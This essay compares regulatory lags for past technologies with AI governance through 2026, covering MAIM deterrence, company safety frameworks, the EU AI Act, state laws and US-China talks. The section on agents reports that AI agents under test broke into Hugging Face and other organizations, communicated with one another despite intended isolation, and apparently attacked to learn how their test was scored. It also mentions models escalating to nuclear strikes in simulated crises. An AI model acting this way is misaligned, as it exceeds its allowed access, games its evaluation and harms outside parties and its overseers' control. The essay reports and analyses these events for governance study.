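| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientific warning, 1974 | 13 years | Ozone hole, no identified deaths | Vienna Convention |
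| Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl accident, 1986 | 5 months | About 30 early deaths | IAEA guidelines |

Some of the quick cases look quick because they are timed from a late event rather than from the technology's first use. The Montreal Protocol came about 57 years after companies began selling CFCs, around 1930. The Chernobyl conventions came 32 years after the Soviet Union first fed nuclear power into a public grid, in 1954. If the steamboat laws are instead timed from the latest disaster, as the Chernobyl conventions usually are, Congress took about ten weeks in 1838 and less than five in 1852.

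Gene splicing shows that governance can catch up without a disaster, since the rules came before anyone was known to have been hurt. The case was unusually favorable, though, because the scientists who found the danger were also doing the research and depended on one agency for money. The Chicago Convention is a second example, but it extended a system that a war had helped to create.

There is less support for the claim that disasters are enough to bring about binding rules. The explosions on the steamboats *Aetna* and *Helen McGregor* led to no federal safety rules. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 nuclear safety convention, but governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2015.

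Disasters seem to speed up the adoption of whatever text has already been drafted. In 1838 Congress had a weak bill and passed a weak law. By 1852 it had the 1840 proposals and fourteen years of evidence about what inspectors did wrong. In 1986 the IAEA had guidelines on warnings and assistance, and governments adopted those long before they agreed on reactor safety. The Cuban missile crisis fits this pattern too, since the main idea of the test ban was already circulating before it.

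High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, became possible in 1998, according to *Regulatory lags for new technology [2013 notes]*. Regulators responded twelve years later, after American share prices briefly collapsed on 6 May 2010. Exchanges already had rules for halting the whole market if the main index fell 10 percent, but it fell only 9.16 percent that day. By 10 June, five weeks after the crash, regulators had extended these rules to individual shares, ordering exchanges to pause trading in any of several hundred large companies' shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes.

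Having a good draft ready does not guarantee that it will become law. The 1832 steamboat bill included the kind of pressure test that probably accounted for most of the safety improvement after 1852, but Congress left it out in 1838. Historians are also more likely to notice drafts that became law than drafts that disappeared, so the cases above probably exaggerate how much preparation helps. The regulated industry's interests also mattered, and rules were easier to adopt once western boat owners, aviation companies or DuPont expected to operate comfortably under them.

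### Has anyone measured the lag?

No dataset seems to measure how long regulation took to arrive across a broad sample of technologies. *Regulatory lags for new technology [2013 notes]* looked for one and found mainly studies of delay within industries that governments already regulated, such as insurance. In one of its examples, telephone and computer hacking began in the mid-1960s, and the United States passed laws specifically against it in the mid-1980s. It concludes that governments respond on the scale of political cycles, but that conclusion rests on a few cases that its author chose.

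*The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* (2019) examines when lawmakers intervened in response to innovations in money, windmills and data storage over several centuries. It finds that changes in society may matter more to regulators than changes in the technology. The history of steamboats fits this finding, as they became a national issue when millions of people moved west and traveled by river. But the article compares selected histories and does not estimate a typical lag.

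Economists have much better data on how quickly people adopt technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries and finds that the average lag before a country adopts a technology is 41 years. This figure does not measure how soon anyone regulates the technology. For AI incidents, Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* reports a lag of about five and a half years. However, 81 of its 90 events had no enforcement date, and nobody outside the project appears to have reviewed the work.

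### The cost of settling too early

The 1838 steamboat act contained at least one rule that made boats more dangerous. Congress wanted to stop fires from burning through the hemp ropes that connected the steering wheel to the rudder, so it required iron rods or chains. These made the boats harder to steer, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1843. The act also required crews to open the safety valves whenever the boat stopped, and Burke later reported that in some conditions this could set off an explosion.

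The 1852 law had similar trouble. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) studies the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced under the act. The guard depended on an alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. Working engineers fought it, and Bernhardt counts it as a failure of scientific technology. By 1854 the inspectors and Congress were discussing problems with the alloy requirement.

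Britain made a longer-lasting mistake with road vehicles. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. These rules were reasonable for the heavy steam engines of the time, which frightened horses and broke up roads. Parliament relaxed the flag requirement in 1878 but kept the speed limits until 1896, by which time France and Germany were selling light petrol cars. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* uses these laws as its example of regulation that caused unintended harm. The damage to the British car industry may have been modest, since petrol cars had existed for only about ten years when Parliament changed the law.

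A rule is less likely to go out of date if it states a purpose and leaves the technical details open. The military analyst Paul Scharre, in an excerpt that BlueDot Impact reprints, gives the example of the treaty on blinding lasers, which bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. But a rule can also fail if its purpose is vague. The 1838 act required safe boilers and let each inspector decide what that meant.

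The other protection is an easy way to revise the rule. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 could add requirements at their annual meetings, and NIH could loosen its guidelines without asking Congress. Members of the Montreal Protocol can decide by a two-thirds vote to speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, without new ratifications. The protocol's original target of halving CFC use was too weak to protect the ozone layer, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

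## How far strategic ideas and rules for AI have come

The starting point for AI could be 2012, when a neural network trained on a large set of photographs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field switched to its method. It could also be November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many governments started to treat AI as urgent. By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, strategists were arguing over a theory of deterrence for advanced AI, and the European Union, China and several American states had passed AI laws. Companies and governments had also weakened, postponed or revoked some of the earliest rules.

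### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known strategic concept for advanced AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They claim that if one country tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter the attempt.

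Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A country with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons much faster than anyone else and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful intentions would not reassure those rivals. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A small lead could then grow very large, or the systems could escape human control, so even allies would have reason to worry. Rivals could also act to prevent this, because the leading companies train their models in huge data centers that are hard to put underground, most of them guard their secrets poorly, and they depend on a fragile supply of chips.

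Sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss these steps in advance, tell one another which kinds of AI research they will not tolerate, and eventually verify what happens in each other's data centers. They also want countries to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

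### Would the threat deter anyone?

Within days of the proposal, three RAND analysts replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They pointed out that a government would lose its AI program whether it gave in to the threat or its rivals attacked, so it might as well keep going.

Adapting Schelling's arithmetic for nuclear threats shows how serious this objection is. Suppose that winning the race is worth *G* to a country and that its rivals have a probability *s* of stopping it through sabotage. If the country would lose only its program, racing is worth (1 − *s*)*G* on average, while not racing is worth nothing. Leaving aside the money spent, the country is better off racing even if sabotage has a 90 percent chance of working. If successful sabotage also brings a loss *L*, such as a war, the threat deters the country when *s* is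 greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). The chance of success must then be above 50 percent if *L* equals *G*, but only above 10 percent if *L* is nine times *G*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any government would race regardless of the consequences if it expected its rivals to keep escalating. This answers the objection, but only by relying on the danger of a wider conflict. The threat then has the problem Kaufmann found in massive retaliation, which is that carrying it out might harm the threatening country more than holding back would.

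Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warned that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They are probably right about the race, but a government that has spent years preparing to sabotage its rival can more easily act on a false alarm.

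Critics have found it hard to say what would trigger the sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists this clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that the proposal does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat of consequences. Abecassis also thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.

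Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that vague red lines often work. They note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. This is weak evidence that vague red lines work, since a country might have many other reasons not to attack the grid.

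In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later divided the theory into three claims and estimated the odds of each. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. Small changes in the estimates change the result considerably. Three estimates of 80 percent would give 51 percent, and three of 50 percent would give about 13 percent.

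Delaney has several reasons for doubt. Even an early superintelligence might fail to disable nuclear weapons whose controls are cut off from outside networks. China might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. The United States could add computing power so gradually that Chinese leaders never saw an obvious moment to act. They would also fear retaliation for an attack on American soil. But he also thinks most governments would take great risks to avoid losing their sovereignty, and that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a race.

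He also argues that ordinary advice to improve a company's computer security conflicts with MAIM beyond a certain point. Someone who wants mutual sabotage to work should favor remote data centers, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should oppose the strictest protection against foreign hackers. Someone who wants the United States to win the race should instead favor strong defenses and data centers that are scattered or underground.

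Other critics worry about what would happen if the defenses became very good. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that if AI projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

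### Closer to Brodie than to a doctrine

MAIM is closer to Brodie's 1946 chapters than to a tested doctrine. In both cases, people outside the armed forces described how deterrence would work before any two rivals could practice it. Brodie did not calculate whether the American retaliatory force would survive an attack, a question Wohlstetter later addressed in his study of the bomber bases. MAIM depends on rivals being able to disable each other's data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the data centers as vulnerable but offer no comparable analysis of how long a given attack would delay a project or how fast its owner could rebuild.

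Brodie also had more evidence to work from. He was writing about a weapon that had destroyed two cities, while superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues write, "remains only a theoretical possibility".

No government is known to have adopted MAIM, and two of the three RAND critics have proposed alternatives that contradict it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Karl Mueller helped to develop "AGI Rideout", named for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to deter conflict by making the systems behind AI more resilient, an idea inspired by the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. This is close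 to Wohlstetter's case for sheltering bombers, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay exposed.

Analysts also disagree about what a national strategy should aim for. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six model strategies for the United States to compare. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) still describes the debates as polarized. Terms such as "arms control" are also unsettled. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats MAIM as a prominent example of arms control, although MAIM relies on a threat of sabotage, which does not need the other side's agreement.

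Armed forces do have doctrine for narrower uses of AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon is also building a command network where AI helps organize and analyze information from every service, and plans to connect nuclear command and control to it.

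As a reason for caution, the same paper describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Most of their actions were peaceful, but a few runs included nuclear strikes. A 2025 experiment with twelve newer models had similar results. Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and a simulated crisis may not predict how a model would behave in a real command system.

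### Companies' own rules

Several AI companies wrote safety rules before most legislatures did. Anthropic published the first detailed framework in September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. The company also committed to pausing training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

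The companies have rewritten these documents repeatedly. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with one built around published safety plans and risk reports, and dropped its original commitment to pause, which had lasted 29 months. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

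A sensible argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But this was equally true in 2023, and a commitment to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company.

The frameworks have still influenced some decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. However, OpenAI itself had defined the level and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. A company can amend such a framework whenever it likes, so none of them counts as settled under the test used for nuclear agreements.

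### The European law and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal regulated AI mainly according to its use, with strict duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. It had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, from writing computer code to answering medical questions. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT made the gap obvious. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models until late in the negotiations, which ended in December 2023.

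| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for AI built into regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

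The Commission can now fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or 15 million euros if that is more. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

The last two dates are late because the European Union postponed them. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, when the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready and businesses were complaining about the cost. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. Postponing part of the law took legislators eight months, compared with more than three years to pass the original.

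China acted sooner on chatbots. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They deal largely with the content these services may produce, and the Chinese government already had detailed rules on content and a censorship agency to apply them.

### American orders and state laws

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The order relied on an existing law, so it did not need a vote in Congress. It was also easy to cancel, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

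States have filled part of the gap. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law made a voluntary company practice a legal duty two years after Anthropic published the first framework, but each company still decides most of what its framework contains.

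New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois passed a narrower law in 2024 that bars employers from using AI in discriminatory ways. It took effect in January 2026.

These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules.

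### The agents that broke into other companies

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on a computer, with little or no human help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had communicated with each other even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

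On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. It reported a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI said its agents had probed American government websites. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation, OpenAI's own report and a report by Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards.

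The companies responded first. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, paused more of its work in September, and delayed the release of its next model. Anthropic suspended some of its tests. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies. But Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

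On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, though those did not follow an attack.

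The accord fits the pattern of steamboats and Chernobyl, in which a crisis speeds up the adoption of whatever text is nearly ready. The companies already had internal safety frameworks, and the accord called for more oversight of that kind, while Congress had no widely supported bill ready.

Existing laws also matched the incidents poorly. California's law requires a report when a company loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured, or when a model deceives its developer in certain dangerous ways outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A company may not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test but injures nobody. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

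### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing similar followed until 2026, when Trump and Xi met several times.

On 21 September 2026, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid exchanges about AI during trade negotiations. After Xi visited Washington later that week, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was named after Trump's preferred term for AI, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

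The US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" was supposed to meet by November, according to the White House (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, calls the November meeting the "next exchange", which suggests that the two governments counted the earlier talks as part of the dialogue.

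Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, explained the plan in a speech on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He expected the leaders to advance it on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. He described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it may not have been working yet.

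Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether their officials also held a separate session of the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the whole of the promised exchange. Bessent announced its main result on CNBC the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives two versions of what they agreed. One is that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that AI should not act on its own in "major" military actions. A ship's gun that automatically fires at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second.

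The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control and prevent its security risks. The quoted remarks do not mention military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work.

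Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions people must make. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still formally involved in the decisions.

Both countries would find it hard to check the other's compliance. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show how an AI system will behave, and an inspector would have even more trouble proving that a person had made a particular decision in a foreign command center.

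The United States and China kept competing throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said this rivalry would not affect the understanding on military AI. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept building weapons while they set up the hotline in 1963, but they had a written agreement on how it would operate.

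### The United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014. They agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by 2026, but governments had not begun formal negotiations on one. The convention's members work by consensus, so any large military power can hold up an agreement.

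The UN has moved faster on studying AI in general. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the Dialogue's first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither has the power to regulate. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 over American objections, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

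### The AI timetable so far

The table counts from both of the possible start dates, 2012 and 2022.

| Step | Date | Years from 2012 | Years from 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on generative AI | August 2023 | 11 | 1 | In force |
| Anthropic's safety framework | September 2023 | 11 | 1 | Rewritten, commitment to pause dropped |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | 11 | 1 | Revoked in January 2025 |
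| EU AI Act | August 2024 | 12 | 2 | In force, some duties postponed |
| MAIM | March 2025 | 13 | 3 | Disputed |
| California's law on large developers | September 2025 | 13 | 3 | In force |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 14 | 4 | Voluntary |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | 14 | 4 | Agreed, not known to be working |

The EU AI Act comes closest to being settled. A new European Parliament and Commission took office within months of its entry into force, and they kept its basic structure, although they postponed some of the duties it imposes. But the Commission has had the power to fine makers of general-purpose models for only four months, and it has not yet shown whether it would use that power against a leading American company over the American government's objections.

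## Whether past waits can be used to forecast AI's

The simplest way to forecast when AI strategy and governance will mature is to add a past lag to an AI start date. The obvious lags to use are two from nuclear history, the 15 years Axelrod gives for the basic ideas to develop and the 18 years from the first bomb to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The start date could be 2012, when researchers turned to deep learning (neural networks with many layers); 2022, when ChatGPT appeared; or 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' computers.

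| Start of the clock | Basic ideas, after 15 years | First agreement between rivals, after 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2012 | 2027 | 2030 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2037 | 2040 |
| First serious agent incidents, 2026 | 2041 | 2044 |

The forecasts for when a usable theory of AI strategy will appear run from 2027 to 2044. Most of the spread comes from the start date, which moves the forecast by 14 years, while the choice of lag moves it by three.

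Nuclear history cannot show which row is right. Both lags are counted from 1945, when the bomb first worked, and people disagree about whether AI has reached the equivalent point. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* discusses a popular comparison between the first atomic test and the possible arrival of superintelligence. If that comparison is right, AI has not yet reached its equivalent of 1945, so there is no start date from which to count 15 or 18 years.

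Adding 18 years to the start dates of older technologies is one way to check the method. For cyber operations, counted from 1998, it gives 2016, one year after governments agreed on the UN norms. For poison gas it gives 1933, eight years after the Geneva Protocol. For strategic bombing it gives 1929, but governments didn't ban the area bombing of cities until 1977. The close result for cyber operations depends on counting from 1998. Counting from 1986 gives 2004, and counting from 2007 gives 2025.

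A more careful forecaster would use all four waits for a first lasting agreement or set of norms: 10 years for gas, 17 for cyber operations, 18 for nuclear weapons and 66 for bombing. If AI's wait is a fifth draw from the same distribution, each of the five is equally likely to be the longest, so AI's has a one-in-five chance of exceeding 66 years. It has the same chance of being shorter than 10. That leaves a 60 percent chance of a wait between 10 and 66 years, which would end between 2032 and 2088 if it began with ChatGPT. Even this range is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out agreements that governments wanted but never reached. It also assumes that AI is the same kind of case as the other four.

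### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, theory or regulation. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, reports and policy briefs, then checked the reference lists of those she chose. She included only works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear case, examined nuclear history or theory closely, and made recommendations.

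Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. In one, the early development of a transformative technology, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concluded that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project, so it would be unsafe for its developers to leave their safety research until the end. Another area is international security and strategy, which includes MAIM and a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

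The third area is international institutions and agreements. Many of these works consider an "IAEA for AI", but most stress that the IAEA model would fit AI poorly. The last area is domestic safety regulation, where researchers borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold. Hatz finds this last group of works quite optimistic.

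Hatz mainly finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Deterrence theory gives analysts a vocabulary for describing a dangerous rivalry. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead. Governments once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium mines, which makes it easier to discuss equally drastic plans for AI. Her selection favored people who already thought the comparison was worth making, so her review is better evidence of how researchers use it than of whether their lessons are right.

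Forecasting a date requires AI to resemble the bomb closely, while these other uses do not. Eighteen years is a good estimate only if the factors that delayed the test ban will delay an AI agreement by about as much. Hatz also notes that early studies tended to compare AI with the 1940s, while recent ones often choose the later period of treaties and inspections. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. A forecaster needs to know how far along the nuclear timeline AI is, and researchers disagree about that.

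In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, also used nuclear history for guidance rather than to predict dates. They pointed out that even enemies racing to build nuclear weapons had found "islands of shared interests", such as keeping the bomb away from terrorists and other countries. They believed that the United States and China, as the only AI superpowers, had only a short time to do the same, and urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI in person that November.

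Kissinger and Allison dismissed calls to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a global authority. They thought such calls repeated nuclear proposals that had failed because no great power forgoes a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe were more impressed by how far the same nuclear proposals got. The history supports both readings, so it is hard to draw a single lesson from it.

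Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and his colleague Christopher LaRoche think the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI makes nuclear governance look more successful than it was. In a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which also appeared in Russian as Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs: Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"), they argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gets credit for restraint that had other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programs under heavy American pressure, while Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programs. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to build it anyway.

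If the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons, its date is a poor guide to when governments brought that spread under control. In that case, forecasting when an AI treaty will be signed may also be a poor way to predict when governments will bring AI under control.

### Would AI's differences lengthen the wait?

Governments designed and built nuclear weapons, but private companies build the leading AI systems. This should lengthen the wait for an international agreement, because a government has to control its own companies before it can promise a rival how they will behave. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of Panda's podcast, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks. The United States had a domestic nuclear law within a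 year of Hiroshima, but it still had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI four years after ChatGPT.

The companies also have commercial reasons to spread their products as widely as possible. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, contrasts this with "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. She adds that Congress can impeach a president and officers can refuse an unlawful launch order, while the heads of AI companies have no democratic mandate and answer to their investors. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, makes a similar argument in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* But he overstates it when he claims that "we ask nothing" of these companies, since California already required the largest ones to publish safety frameworks and report some incidents.

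Private development may shorten the wait for good ideas, however. Critics of AI policy can experiment with a leading model for a small fee, whereas secrecy led able outsiders such as Patrick Blackett into mistakes about hydrogen bombs. But critics still have to wait for the newest models, which companies test internally before anyone else can use them.

AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. Rules that cover all of them will probably take longer than a test ban did, because hospitals, employers and armies want different things from AI. A narrow rule could come much sooner. Hatz finds that proposals for AI arms control often focus on specific military capabilities because a broad ban would be so hard to enforce.

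In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND compares AI with four earlier technologies and suggests that different kinds of AI need different governance. He thinks an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical equipment that others can monitor. AI that poses little risk may need only the kind of governance the Internet has. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking at how genetic engineering is governed and urges caution about copying the governance of encryption.

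Vermeer's categories imply very different waits. The first nuclear test ban took 18 years, while biologists had guidelines for gene splicing within three. An AI system can also change category, because a new model might need an enormous data center to train, as nuclear technology needs large facilities, but thousands of people may be able to run it once somebody publishes it. Even then, guidelines for AI would probably take longer than three years, because American biologists depended largely on one government agency for money and AI companies do not.

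AI is harder to keep from spreading than nuclear weapons. Governments can track the materials for a bomb, but people can copy, transfer and adapt an AI model, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* ("The atomic bomb is not a model for governing AI"), a Romanian account of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Several proposals would control the chips instead. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested an agreement under which only countries with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful chips. But chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than uranium. Chip controls also do little about models already released. A limit on who may have advanced AI could take longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, or come too late to matter.

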